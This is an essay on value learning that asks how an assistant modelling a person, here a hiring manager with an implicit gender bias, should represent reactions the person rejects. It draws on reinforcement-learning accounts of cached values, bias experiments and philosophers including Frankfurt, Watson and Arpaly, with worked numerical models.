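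Suppose that early in her career the manager hired ten women, and after each hire a colleague told her that the woman had done badly. If each report counts as a reward of −1, α is 0.1 and V starts at 0, then each report moves V a tenth of the way from its current value to −1. V is −0.1 after the first report, −0.19 after the second and −0.271 after the third. After n reports, V = −(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about −0.65 when n is 10.

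She then discovers that the colleague faked all ten reports. Her map of the world can change at once, because she now knows that she has no evidence against these women. But the update rule changes V only when another outcome arrives, so V stays at −0.65. If later hires produce neutral outcomes, with a reward of 0, V rises to about −0.23 after ten hires and comes within 0.1 of zero after eighteen. If the low value leads her to avoid hiring women, she may never see those outcomes.

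Such a process would explain how a fully informed person can still react badly. Hackel et al. (2019) raise the possibility that habit-like learning of this kind contributes to social behaviour that conflicts with people's goals. The evidence on whether implicit bias works this way has shifted.

In *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019) tested the account on 2,354 people. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. One group always led to a horizontal bar and the other to a vertical bar. One bar earned participants five points and the other lost them five. Next, some participants watched the bars swap outcomes, without choosing or seeing either group. Only a model-based learner can infer from this that the better group is now the worse one, because a model-free learner would need new experience of the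 groups.

Participants made the inference when researchers asked them directly. Across three studies, the swap shifted their explicit evaluations by 0.87 standard deviations but their IAT scores by only 0.03 (95% interval from −0.08 to 0.15). Doubling the number of swapped trials from 20 to 40 made no difference. When participants instead chose between the groups again and experienced the new outcomes themselves, IAT scores moved by 0.42, so the scores weren't fixed by first impressions. The results closely resembled a cached value that isn't updated by what the person knows.

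Six years later, one of the researchers helped to overturn that reading. Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that participants had inferred something about the groups' characters. If Laapians had seemed generous, a change made without their knowledge would give no reason to think worse of them, and even a perfect model-based learner would keep preferring them. In a replication with 751 people, participants did judge the initially rewarding group to be slightly more moral, and the swap changed neither that judgement nor how warmly they said they felt towards the groups.

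The researchers then removed the social element. Participants fed pinecones or seeds into a machine that dispensed food or water, which made a piglet grow or shrink. Some later learned that food and water had swapped effects, and others that the goal was now to have the smallest pig. On the IAT, the automatic preference for the initially better fuel was 0.38 among people who learned of neither change, and 0.21 or 0.22 among those who learned of one. Another experiment used the Affect Misattribution Procedure, in which people briefly see a picture and then judge whether an unrelated abstract painting is pleasant. On that measure, the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

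These results rule out the strict claim that automatic evaluations ignore a person's model of the world. Participants' deliberate ratings also fell only part of the way, so the preference that remained on the IAT was not specific to automatic responses and need not be a leftover cached value. Participants had only 20 trials of experience with the pinecones, so the experiments don't show how an attitude built up over decades would respond.

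Melnikoff and Kurdi offer two explanations. Model-based calculation might run automatically. Alternatively, people might use their model of the world to imagine outcomes, and then update the cached value as if they had experienced them. On the second explanation, imagining ten neutral hires could bring the manager's V from −0.65 to −0.23, just as making them would.

Real people also bring expectations to what they learn. In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024) told participants that one group came from a safe, prosperous place and another from a poor, violent one. Participants then played 160 rounds of a game in which they chose between members of the two groups and saw whether the person they chose shared a point. On average, both groups shared equally often. In a later test, participants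 still favoured the group with the better reputation, even though accurate choices earned them money.

The best-fitting model added a separate starting value and learning rate for each group to the update rule. Participants started with a lower value for the group with the bad reputation and did not raise it enough when its members shared. Someone who starts at −0.5 and receives ten rewards of 1 reaches about 0.48 if the learning rate α is 0.1, but only 0.10 if α is 0.05.

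Warnings did not prevent the effect. In one experiment, researchers told 106 people that the descriptions were unreliable stereotypes and to attend only to individual players. In another, 154 people had to pass a quiz on these instructions before starting. The regression coefficients for group membership were 0.57 and 0.44, compared with 0.36 in a similar experiment without the warning. When 87 participants in an earlier study had unlimited time to decide how much money to entrust to each player, the group's reputation had no statistically significant effect (p = .14). This is some evidence that deliberation helps, but the trust task differed from the game in other ways besides time, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

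Participants also mistakenly reported that the favoured group had shared more often. In the study that checked, this misperception did not fully explain the biased choices, so both beliefs and learned values seem to have been biased. The manager's impression that the man is "a slightly better fit" each time could have a similar origin.

Cached values can reflect somebody else's preferences. In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, Schultner, Lindström and colleagues (2024) had new participants watch recordings of earlier players who had read the stereotypes. The observers had not read them, but they picked up the players' group preferences (a correlation of .29 among 290 students). They did not notice that the players favoured one group, and thought instead that its members had shared more. A manager who trained under a biased boss might likewise acquire the boss's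 preference and believe she learned it from her own experience of who does well.

A cached value ranks options, as a reward function does, so an observer who sees only choices could easily confuse the two. But the reward function determines the reward r, whereas the cached value V is the learner's running estimate of it. If that estimate is out of date or distorted by another person's choices, the learner is mistaken about how to get what they want, which points to the error model. The separate-component model is more suitable if the cached value competes with a considered judgement and the balance between them varies. Stress and demands on working memory reduce people's use of model-based calculation, which is evidence that the balance does vary.

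The table gives the closest match for each account, supposing that it is true of the manager.

| Account | Source of the lean | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Alief | A cue that sets off a feeling and an urge to act | Separate-component |
| Unconscious belief | A false belief about women's abilities | Error |
| Patchy endorsement | A state that supports only some inferences | Separate-component |
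| Single stored attitude (MODE) | A liking for male colleagues | Preference, if likings count as wants |
| In-between belief | Partial belief that the candidates are equal | Error |
| Attitude as a trait | A mixture of feelings, associations and beliefs | Preference, if likings count as wants |
| Situation | Stereotypes that her surroundings bring to mind | Separate-component |
| Several kinds | Different causes in different tasks | A separate choice for each task |
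| Cached value | A distorted or outdated estimate of reward | Error, or separate-component if its influence varies |

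## Does rejecting a reaction make it any less one's own?

Knowing what causes the manager's lean would not settle whether it belongs among her values. Even if she simply likes male colleagues better, she can reject that feeling, and a designer would still have to decide whether her rejection matters. Many philosophers think it does, because they hold that a person's values are the motives she endorses. Their theories explain why a craving need not be a value, but have more trouble explaining why endorsement should be decisive. The story of Huckleberry Finn suggests that sometimes it should not be.

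### Desires about desires

The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) singles out "second-order volitions", in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

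Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. Because he has taken sides, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, although in a literal sense the craving is his. The "wanton" addict may plan cleverly to get the drug but never considers whether he wants his desire for it to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. An observer who recorded only the doses could not tell the three men apart.

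Once the manager has seen her record, she resembles the unwilling addict. In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) concludes that a desire a person rejects gives them no reason to act. He imagines a loving father who has a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill his son. Frankfurt thinks it would be absurd to say that this desire gives the father a weak reason to kill him, which stronger reasons outweigh. A reward function built on this view would give the manager's lean a weight of zero, however often it moved her. But Frankfurt thinks that to be free of responsibility for a tendency, a person must renounce it and struggle conscientiously to keep it from affecting what they do, not just feel dismay at it.

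David Lewis built a theory of value on a similar idea, that to value something is to desire to desire it. In his example, an addict desires a high but wishes he didn't, so he does not value it. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989) defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. His theory therefore covers things that a person has never thought about.

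### Values as judgements

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson agrees that people can want what they don't value, but he denies that valuing is a higher kind of wanting. He argues that a person's values are their judgements about what is good or worth doing, and that appetites and emotions arise independently of these judgements. Someone may therefore see nothing good in what they desire, like a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Or they may see some good in it but want it more than they think it is worth.

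A model of a person should distinguish the desires he sees some value in from those he sees no value in. Watson contrasts two men who reject their sexual desires. One sees value in sex but judges that celibacy will make his life more fulfilling, so he gives something up. The other believes his desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is losing anything. The man who has given up smoking could be like either of them. If he thinks a cigarette after dinner is a real pleasure but not worth the risk, the pleasure belongs in his reward function, where his health outweighs it. If he sees nothing good in smoking, the discomfort still gives him a reason to get rid of the craving, but smoking is only one way to do that. In both cases he might say he wishes he didn't want to smoke.

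Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Someone brought up to think that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the idea of it while seeing no justification for staying married. In Watson's view, this aversion comes from their upbringing and doesn't express their values.

### Why should the higher desire have authority?

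Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is just another desire. If the unwilling addict has two conflicting desires and forms a third about which should prevail, he has three desires, and nothing explains why the third is more his own than the other two. If he also has a third-order desire to be guided by his second-order one, that desire would need the backing of a fourth-order desire, and so on. A person might also be indifferent to their second-order desires, just as the wanton is indifferent to his cravings.

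Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, arguing that when someone commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to ask a question doesn't answer it. And if commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, the ranking of desires seems unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action. Watson thinks they usually do, because they ask what is most worth doing and seldom ask which of their desires they want to be moved by.

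In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone confident that further checks would give the same answer can stop without being arbitrary. His 2005 lectures describe a wholehearted person as one whose motive conflicts with no higher-order desire. Since the absence of conflict is not a desire, it doesn't need another desire to approve it. The lectures also treat acceptance of one's own motives as the normal condition, and this acceptance may be no more than weary resignation. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but argues that they fail to explain what makes someone a person. The accounts also make wholeheartedness rather easy to achieve, since the manager had no conflict about her lean while she was unaware of it.

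The philosopher Michael Bratman locates the authority to represent where a person stands in decisions and policies. *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (Bratman, 1996) proposes that a person identifies with a desire by deciding to treat it as a reason when working out what to do, and then doing so. His later theory gives a central role to policies about how much weight to give different considerations. According to *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), plans and policies settle questions in advance, rule out options and connect what a person does today to what they did before and will do later. On broadly Lockean theories of personal identity, such connections are part of what makes someone the same person over time. A policy can therefore represent where a person stands because it helps organise their life, without support from any higher desire.

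This fits the manager well. Her policy of judging candidates on their qualifications might shape how she writes advertisements, which interview questions she chooses and whether she objects when a colleague plays favourites. Her lean has also lasted at least a year, but she has never planned anything around it. However, a policy gets this authority from its role, not from what it recommends. If another manager had a firm policy of hiring men and occasionally felt a pang of fairness towards a woman, Bratman's theory would seem to give the policy authority over the pang.

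Watson also has to explain why judgements have authority. He points out that a person can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values. Someone who stepped back from all of them would have no standpoint from which to choose. This is a good reason to think people need some values, but it doesn't guarantee that they can correctly say what theirs are.

### Huckleberry Finn

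In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy in the slaveholding South who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from the woman who owns him, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or Black. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong. Later he writes a letter revealing where Jim is and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim's kindness and tears the letter up, expecting to go to hell for it.

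The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's reluctance to return Jim to slavery expresses better values than his principles do, because it responds to the facts that make betraying Jim wrong. Through their time together, Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, although he never puts this into words. Arpaly concludes that Huck deserves credit for what he regards as weakness. If endorsement settled what a person values, Huck would instead seem to value returning Jim to slavery, and his reluctance would be an obstacle like the unwilling addict's craving.

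Frankfurt has a partial reply, because he says second-order volitions need not be moral judgements. When Huck tears up the letter, he may want loyalty to move him even though he thinks it wicked. In that case he endorses his loyalty in Frankfurt's sense. The reply works less well for the meeting with the armed men, when Huck tries to give Jim away and fails.

Watson might say that Huck's conscience is only the product of his upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. But the person with that aversion sees no justification for staying married, whereas Huck sees every justification for turning Jim in and none for protecting him. Watson conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that people can fully embrace a course of action they don't judge to be best.

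Huck and the manager each sincerely hold a principle, and each has an automatic reaction that leads them to act against it. Yet most readers today would take Huck's reaction as a sign of who he really is and treat the manager's as a flaw that she is right to disown. This may be because readers approve of loyalty to Jim, disapprove of favouring men, and see whichever motive they approve of as the person's own. A defender of slavery would presumably have said that Huck's conscience was the real Huck. Some experiments on how ordinary people attribute values support this explanation. If nothing else explains the difference, a designer who puts Huck's reaction in the reward function and the manager's in the planner is relying on a normative assumption, specifically a moral one.

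An observer could also detect other differences between the two without taking a moral view, though. Huck's reluctance depends on what Jim is like and how he has treated Huck, and it would probably have weakened if Jim had been cruel. The manager's lean depends on a candidate's sex, which tells her very little about the person in front of her. Huck's loyalty is also connected to much of the rest of his life. He apologises to Jim for a trick that hurt him and takes risks to keep him free. Murray (2017) argues in *Hijacking Reason* that some implicit attitudes count as forms of caring because they are under pressure to fit together. For example, a person can't comfortably tie their own well-being to both sides of a feud. If the manager's lean only tips close decisions, it may be under no such pressure. When they recognise what they are doing, the manager is dismayed, while Huck eventually gives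 up trying to reform.

The results of these tests don't always match the moral verdict. Suppose another manager gives a job to an old friend, against her own rule of impartiality. Her loyalty rests on years of knowing him and shows in much of her life, so it passes roughly the same tests as Huck's. Many people would still think she should have followed the rule. The tests can therefore help an observer work out what someone cares about, but ranking that above the person's principles, as Arpaly does for Huck, takes a moral judgement. The more troubling result for value learning doesn't depend on a moral judgement. Anyone who relied on Huck's sincere account of right and wrong would miss that he cares about Jim.

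### Three meanings of "unendorsed"

Huck and the unwilling addict have both considered their reactions and rejected them, at least for a time. But people also call a reaction unendorsed when someone has never thought about it, or rejects it only in public.

Before her colleague showed her the record, the manager had no opinion about her lean because she didn't know about it. Frankfurt's work doesn't settle whether the lean was her own at that stage. In the terms of his 1971 essay, she was acting wantonly in this one respect, so she neither wanted the motive nor wanted to be without it. On his later view that acceptance is the default, the lean could be hers until she objected. Neither description captures the fact that she would have objected at any time if someone had shown her the evidence. Lewis's theory handles this better because it is based on what a person would value under ideal conditions.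 But as with any idealised preference, somebody has to predict what that would be, and another manager might look at the same record and decide that her instincts had been sound.

A third manager might express dismay to her colleague while privately thinking that men are more reliable. She endorses her reaction and hides it, so a preference model fits her. Levy, in *Am I A Racist?*, accepts that concealment explains part of the gap between the attitudes people report and how they behave. In surveys of white Southerners in the US, the share who said they would not vote for a Black presidential candidate fell from 48% in 1972 to 6% in 2010. Some of those who changed their answer may only have become more discreet. Levy doubts that discretion explains most of the change, because a rule against voicing racist opinions could hardly take hold and last while a very large minority still held them.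 This is a reasonable argument about a population, but it does little to help an observer decide whether a particular manager means what she says.

### Biases that work through reasoning

In one sense the manager had been reflecting all along. She compared the files each time and concluded that the man was a slightly better fit. But the bias altered her deliberation, which Murray calls "hijacking". He thinks this is more disturbing than a reaction that overpowers a person's judgement, as fear does on the Skywalk, or one that affects behaviour without passing through deliberation.

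His main example is a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, in which participants made recommendations about college applicants. Race made no significant difference when an applicant's school grades and admission test scores were both strong or both weak. When only one was strong, participants recommended white applicants more often than Black ones. They also rated whichever credential the Black applicant was weak in as more important for admission in general.

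Murray attributes this pattern to implicit bias, but openly prejudiced participants could also have produced it by choosing the criteria that gave them the result they wanted. The experiment also compared groups who saw different applicants, so it doesn't show how any one person would have changed their criteria. It still suggests that a principle such as "grades matter most" can result from the bias it appears to justify.

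This makes Watson's test harder to apply. He recognises that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement, so he looks to what they think in a cool moment, before or after the desire takes hold. That works for anger or drunkenness, which pass. But if the manager's lean affects her whenever she reads an application, she never assesses candidates without it. She could review any single decision calmly and honestly and still endorse it, because the lean shaped the criteria she would use. She would see that her criteria kept changing in men's favour only if she compared a year of decisions. She may therefore endorse every choice but reject the pattern they form. Her verdict on the pattern deserves more weight because it draws on evidence that no single pair of files contains.

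### Is a person with an implicit bias a racist?

Levy asks the related question of whether people who sincerely believe in racial equality are racists if they also have implicit biases. He has a personal interest in the question, since his own IAT result shows a moderate racial bias. He tries out three accounts of racism.

Levy does not count implicit attitudes as beliefs, so if racism consists of beliefs, these people are not racists in the full sense. One of his reasons is an experiment in which participants learned that one new group behaved well and another badly, and then heard that the researchers had mixed the two groups up. Their explicit attitudes reversed, but their implicit ones did not. If racism consists of feelings such as hatred or ill will, the mild anxiety or disgust that researchers associate with implicit bias does not amount to racism, since a person can feel anxious around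 someone and still wish them well.

Levy thinks that if racism consists of behaviour, explicit attitudes influence it more than implicit ones do. He describes voters in the 2008 American presidential election who had strong implicit but weak explicit prejudice. They tended to stay at home or vote for a third-party candidate rather than vote for John McCain, Barack Obama's main opponent. Their implicit bias affected their behaviour, but their explicit attitudes limited its effect.

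On all three accounts, Levy answers with a firm no and a tentative yes. He says people like him are "a little bit racist", and he means the argument to cover other prejudices, so the manager would be a little bit sexist. His answer is more useful than a simple yes or no because it still counts her lean even though she disapproves of it.

The argument about behaviour also offers a reason to identify people with their principles, whether or not those principles are good. But Levy overstates the evidence for it. He cites the synthesis by Oswald and colleagues to support his claim that explicit attitudes predict behaviour far better than implicit ones, yet in that synthesis simple self-reports predicted behaviour no better than the IAT. The manager's principles may well govern most of her decisions, since most are easy and go to the stronger candidate. But if her bias decided nearly every case,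 the same reasoning would identify her with the bias, however sincerely she rejected it.

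## How can the reaction be written into a model of a person?

A designer who agrees with Levy that the manager's lean counts for something must still decide where to put it in a model of her and how much weight to give it. Two models can predict all her decisions equally well but lead an assistant to rank the same two candidates in opposite orders.

### Biases of different types

Armstrong's 2021 classification of biases sorts them by type, as the term is used in mathematics and programming. An object's type specifies what it takes in and what it gives back. For example, a reward function takes an outcome and returns a number, while a planner takes a whole reward function and returns behaviour.

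He treats weakness of will, or akrasia, as a change of weights. Suppose the man who has given up smoking values a cigarette after dinner at 2 and the harm to his health at −5. The total is −3, so he refrains. If akrasia triples the weight of immediate pleasures, the total becomes 6 − 5 = 1, and he smokes. Akrasia has changed only the relative weight of two things he already cared about.

A model can represent bounded rationality, or limited reasoning power, by keeping the person's weights the same and changing how the person predicts consequences. An employer who thinks only about a recruit's first six months may want exactly what a more far-sighted employer wants but hire a different candidate.

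Prejudice has the type of a preference because "a man rather than a woman" compares two options, just as "an experienced candidate rather than a novice" does. Armstrong leaves some cases open. For example, anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways someone's estimate, could have the type of a preference or be a flaw in a rule of thumb.

A bias's type limits how a designer can write it down, but doesn't determine whether the person wants it. A bonus for men can be part of the manager's reward function, or her planner can add the same bonus by mistake. Armstrong also warns about circular definitions. Many accounts define a person's idealised preferences as the ones left after removing their biases. If they also define a bias as a departure from the person's preferences, each definition depends on the other, and the designer has to define one of the two on other grounds.

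### Same choices, opposite rankings

Suppose the manager's firm scores qualifications in points, and each extra point adds 1 to the log-odds that she picks a candidate. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that she picks one candidate divided by the probability that she picks the other, as on the left side of the earlier equation.) When a man and a woman are equally qualified, she picks the man 62% of the time. Since 62/38 is about 1.63, and the natural logarithm of 1.63 is 0.49, being a man affects her choice as much as about half an extra point would.

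The preference model puts this half-point into what she wants:

R(candidate) = q + 0.49 · m

Here q is the candidate's qualifications in points, and m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The planner is the standard noisy planner, with β = 1. In this model, the manager would give up almost half a point of qualification to hire a man.

Designers who use inverse reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback get this model by default. Tan and colleagues observe that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same assumption about preferences.

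The error model leaves sex out of the reward function and puts the half-point into the planner:

R(candidate) = q

ln [P(man) / P(woman)] = R(man) − R(woman) + 0.49

The manager now wants only the best-qualified candidate, but chooses as if every man's file were half a point stronger than it is.

The two models give the same log-odds for every possible pair of candidates, so recording more of these choices could not help decide between them. This is a simple case of a general proof about what behaviour can reveal. However, the models lead an assistant to act differently. An assistant has no reason to copy the manager's random noise, so it always puts the candidate with the higher reward under the model it uses first.

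| Woman's lead in points | Manager picks the man | Assistant using the preference model | Assistant using the error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | Man first | Tie |
| 0.3 | 55% | Man first | Woman first |
| 0.6 | 47% | Woman first | Woman first |

When the woman leads by 0.3 points, the log-odds of picking the man are 0.49 − 0.3 = 0.19. Under the preference model, the man's reward is higher by 0.19, so an assistant using that model always puts him first, even though the chance of picking him is only about 55%. An assistant using the error model always puts the woman first. The two assistants disagree whenever her lead is between 0 and 0.49 points.

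### When the lean depends on haste

Suppose those figures come from decisions the manager made in a rush. When she takes her time, she picks the man in only 52.5% of equal pairs, which is a log-odds of 0.10. A separate-component model explains the change by giving the reaction its own term:

ln [P(man) / P(woman)] = q(man) − q(woman) + k · a

Here a is the strength of her automatic reaction, and k is how much it influences her choice in a given situation. A designer can estimate only the product of the two from her choices, and so can set k to 1 for rushed decisions, which makes a equal to 0.49. When she takes her time, k falls to about 0.2.

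A designer can also patch the other two models by making them depend on whether she is rushed. The preference model then gives men a bonus of 0.49 points when she is rushed and 0.10 when she isn't. In the error model, her mistake is larger when she is rushed.

Many ordinary wants depend on the situation, so giving her a taste for men that grows with haste is less contrived than it may sound. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* points out that many people eat popcorn at the cinema and almost nowhere else, and may want it there strongly enough to break a diet. The post attributes this to reinforcement, which ties a response to a context as well as to a stimulus. But someone who simply thinks popcorn goes well with a film would behave the same way, so a want that depends on context needn't be an error.

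Keeping the preference model's bonus at 0.49 and changing only the noise does not work. To bring the log-odds between equally good candidates down to 0.10, β would have to fall from 1 to about 0.2 when the manager takes her time. The model would then predict that she gets worse at telling good candidates from bad ones. Between two women, one of them a point better, she would pick the better one 55% of the time instead of 73%. Her actual choices between candidates of the same sex could rule this version of the model out.

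The successful patches fit the data as well as a separate component does, so the case for the separate component has to rest on something else. One consideration is that it may need fewer parameters. If haste strengthens automatic reactions in general, the same k should apply to the manager's other leans. Suppose she also favours graduates of her old university, by 0.30 when rushed. The separate-component model predicts that this lean will shrink to about 0.06 when she takes her time. That prediction might be wrong, but the patched models can't make one without an extra number estimated from more data.

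A separate component also distinguishes how much a reaction influences the manager from how much it ought to count when an assistant acts for her. If c is the second quantity, ranging from 0 to 1, the assistant scores a man at q + 0.49 · c. When c is 0, the assistant ranks candidates as it would under the error model, and when c is 1, as it would under the original preference model. If the woman leads by 0.3 points, the order flips when c passes 0.61. Knowing k doesn't tell the designer what c should be. For example, the former smoker may hardly notice his craving at work and find it overwhelming after dinner, but reject it just as firmly both times.

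The 0.10 that remains when the manager takes her time also has two possible explanations that fit her choices. The reaction may persist at a fifth of its strength. Or it may disappear, leaving a small but settled preference for men worth 0.10 points, to which haste adds another 0.39.

Economists have developed models of this general kind in much more detail. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, divide a person into two systems. The deliberate one always picks the option it ranks highest, and the automatic one picks each option with a probability proportional to its attractiveness:

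P(x) = (1 − α) · w(x) / Σ w(y) + α · d(x)

P(x) is the probability of choosing option x, and α is the probability that the deliberate system makes the decision. The term d(x) is 1 for the option that the deliberate system ranks highest and 0 for the rest. The attractiveness w(x) can reflect how familiar or eye-catching an option is as well as how useful it is, and the sum runs over all available options y. In this model only one system makes each decision, whereas the log-odds formula adds the two systems' influences together.

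Suppose the manager's deliberate system ranks the slightly better-qualified woman first, while her automatic system rates the man four times as attractive a choice and therefore picks him 80% of the time. If α is 0.31, she picks him in 0.69 × 80%, or about 55%, of decisions. If more time raises α to 0.44, the figure drops to 45%. The log-odds formula gives the same two percentages for a woman who leads by 0.3 points.

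Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover the attractiveness values, the deliberate ranking and α, if the person fits the model. The proof assumes that one part of the manager ranks options with perfect consistency. To learn her values from her choices, a designer would also have to assume that this part's ranking reflects her values. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the formula also describes someone who remembers the best option with probability α and otherwise chooses by attractiveness, or someone who trusts a published ranking with probability α. The model outperformed several standard ones on data about choices between earlier and later rewards, which supports it as a way of predicting choices.

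In the basic version, α is constant, but an extension lets it vary with the set of options. The economists Tom Cunningham and Jonathan de Quidt have a formula in which an implicit preference's influence depends on what the person is comparing.

### Liking, wanting and approving

A model may need more than one automatic component, because people can be drawn to things they don't enjoy. In *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, Nandi (2018) uses a distinction from research on reward in the brain to split preferences into three kinds. Liking is the pleasure a person experiences. Wanting is the pull that triggers an action. Approving is a reasoned judgement that something fits the person's goals or self-image.

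Wanting, liking and approving can occur in any combination. Addicts who no longer enjoy their drug want it without liking or approving of it. Many people like a hobby and approve of it but can rarely bring themselves to start. In the manager's lean, she wants something without approving of it, and she may or may not like working with men.

Nandi proposes learning separate reward functions for liking, wanting and approving. Facial expressions or questionnaires would provide evidence of liking, inverse reinforcement learning would infer wanting from behaviour, and people would rate how much they approve of each state of affairs. The three functions must then be combined, and Nandi illustrates several ways of doing this with the example of Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth.

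| Bob's situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under a rule that copies the wanting score, the assistant lets Bob eat the sugar. Another rule subtracts each of the three scores from 100, squares the results, adds them up and makes the total negative, which penalises low scores heavily. Eating the sugar again ranks highest, at −27,525, compared with −29,025 for never seeing it and −33,425 for resisting it.

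The most elaborate rule uses thresholds. If the lowest of the three scores is below −5, the rule uses that score. Otherwise, it uses the approval score if that is negative and the average of all three if it isn't. Eating the sugar gets −10, resisting gets −20, and never seeing it gets about 1.7, so the assistant should keep sugar out of Bob's sight, which seems sensible. But if the sugar is already on the table, the same rule ranks eating it above resisting, even though Bob approves of resisting and disapproves of eating. Resisting ranks last because Bob's reluctance to do it has the lowest score of any reaction to the three outcomes.

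Nandi sets three requirements for a good rule: an option that is better on all three scores should rank higher, approval should be able to veto the result, and the three functions should stay within a certain range of each other. Nandi says the threshold rule meets all three, but taken literally it fails the first. An option that scores −4.5 for liking, −4.5 for wanting and −1 for approving gets −1 overall. An option with −4, −4 and 0 is better on all three but gets only about −2.7, because it passes the second threshold and so receives the average.

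Another problem is that the result depends on the choice of units. If an assistant adds up Bob's scores, eating sugar beats never seeing it by 15 to 5. If it doubles all the approval scores first, never seeing sugar wins by 10 to 5. Nandi recognises that the three functions need a common scale, but rescaling them requires deciding how much a unit of approval is worth in units of craving. One of Nandi's suggestions is to ask people for their meta-preferences about how to combine the three. This would use people's considered views to determine how much those same views count, so it faces the objection that Watson raised against Frankfurt.

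Readers' comments on *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* raise other difficulties. One commenter mentions a soldier who obeys an order without liking, wanting or approving of it, which is a problem for the idea that wanting always comes before acting. Another suspects that any realistic rule for combining liking, wanting and approving would be very complicated and would depend on factors that cut across these categories. The scheme is probably more useful as a list of evidence to collect about the manager than as a formula for her values, and even the list is incomplete. *Preferences over non-rewards*, a post about learning human values, argues that some of them don't fit neatly into a planner and a reward function, and gives preferences about one's own preferences as an example. The manager's wish to be rid of her lean is one of these, and a reward function that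 scores only candidates can't represent it.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

The error model assumes that the manager has a true ranking of candidates, which her psychology distorts. Economists have long argued about this kind of assumption. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) accepts that the gap seems irrational but finds nothing that shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

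Many behavioural economists nonetheless treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. Their method, called preference purification, tries to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. One version closely resembles the error model. In it, a hypothetical doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky options. The doctor fits a model with parameters for distorted probabilities and for the fear of losses, then resets those parameters to the values an ideally consistent chooser would have. This is the same kind of operation as setting the manager's 0.49 to zero.

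Infante and colleagues object that this pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that no known psychology explains how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. They don't think deliberate thinking can be this inner agent either. It evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly assist it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself. This also counts against Masatlioglu and Vu's deliberate system, although they later relax the assumption that it is perfectly rational.

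The objection also applies to people who reason perfectly. Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. Infante and colleagues ask what he would pick if he had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the same feelings as before. He would know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but he might still find that neither outweighs the other and follow his inclination towards whichever is at the front. This breaks no rule of sound reasoning, so removing all of Joe's errors would not necessarily reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

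The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts about the ordinary Joe show that he would rather have the fruit. The manager's dismay at her record is the same kind of evidence.

*‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the answer from Infante and colleagues, describes Joe in more detail. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might equally have regretted the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking Joe which of these moments reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when he gives it.

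This is a good reply about cake, but Joe values the pleasure of eating cake, whereas the manager sees nothing of value in favouring men. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when confusing tariffs lead people to pay more than they need to for the same energy. If the firm's points measure qualifications as objectively as a bill measures cost, passing over a woman who leads by 0.3 points is a similar mistake by the manager's own standard.

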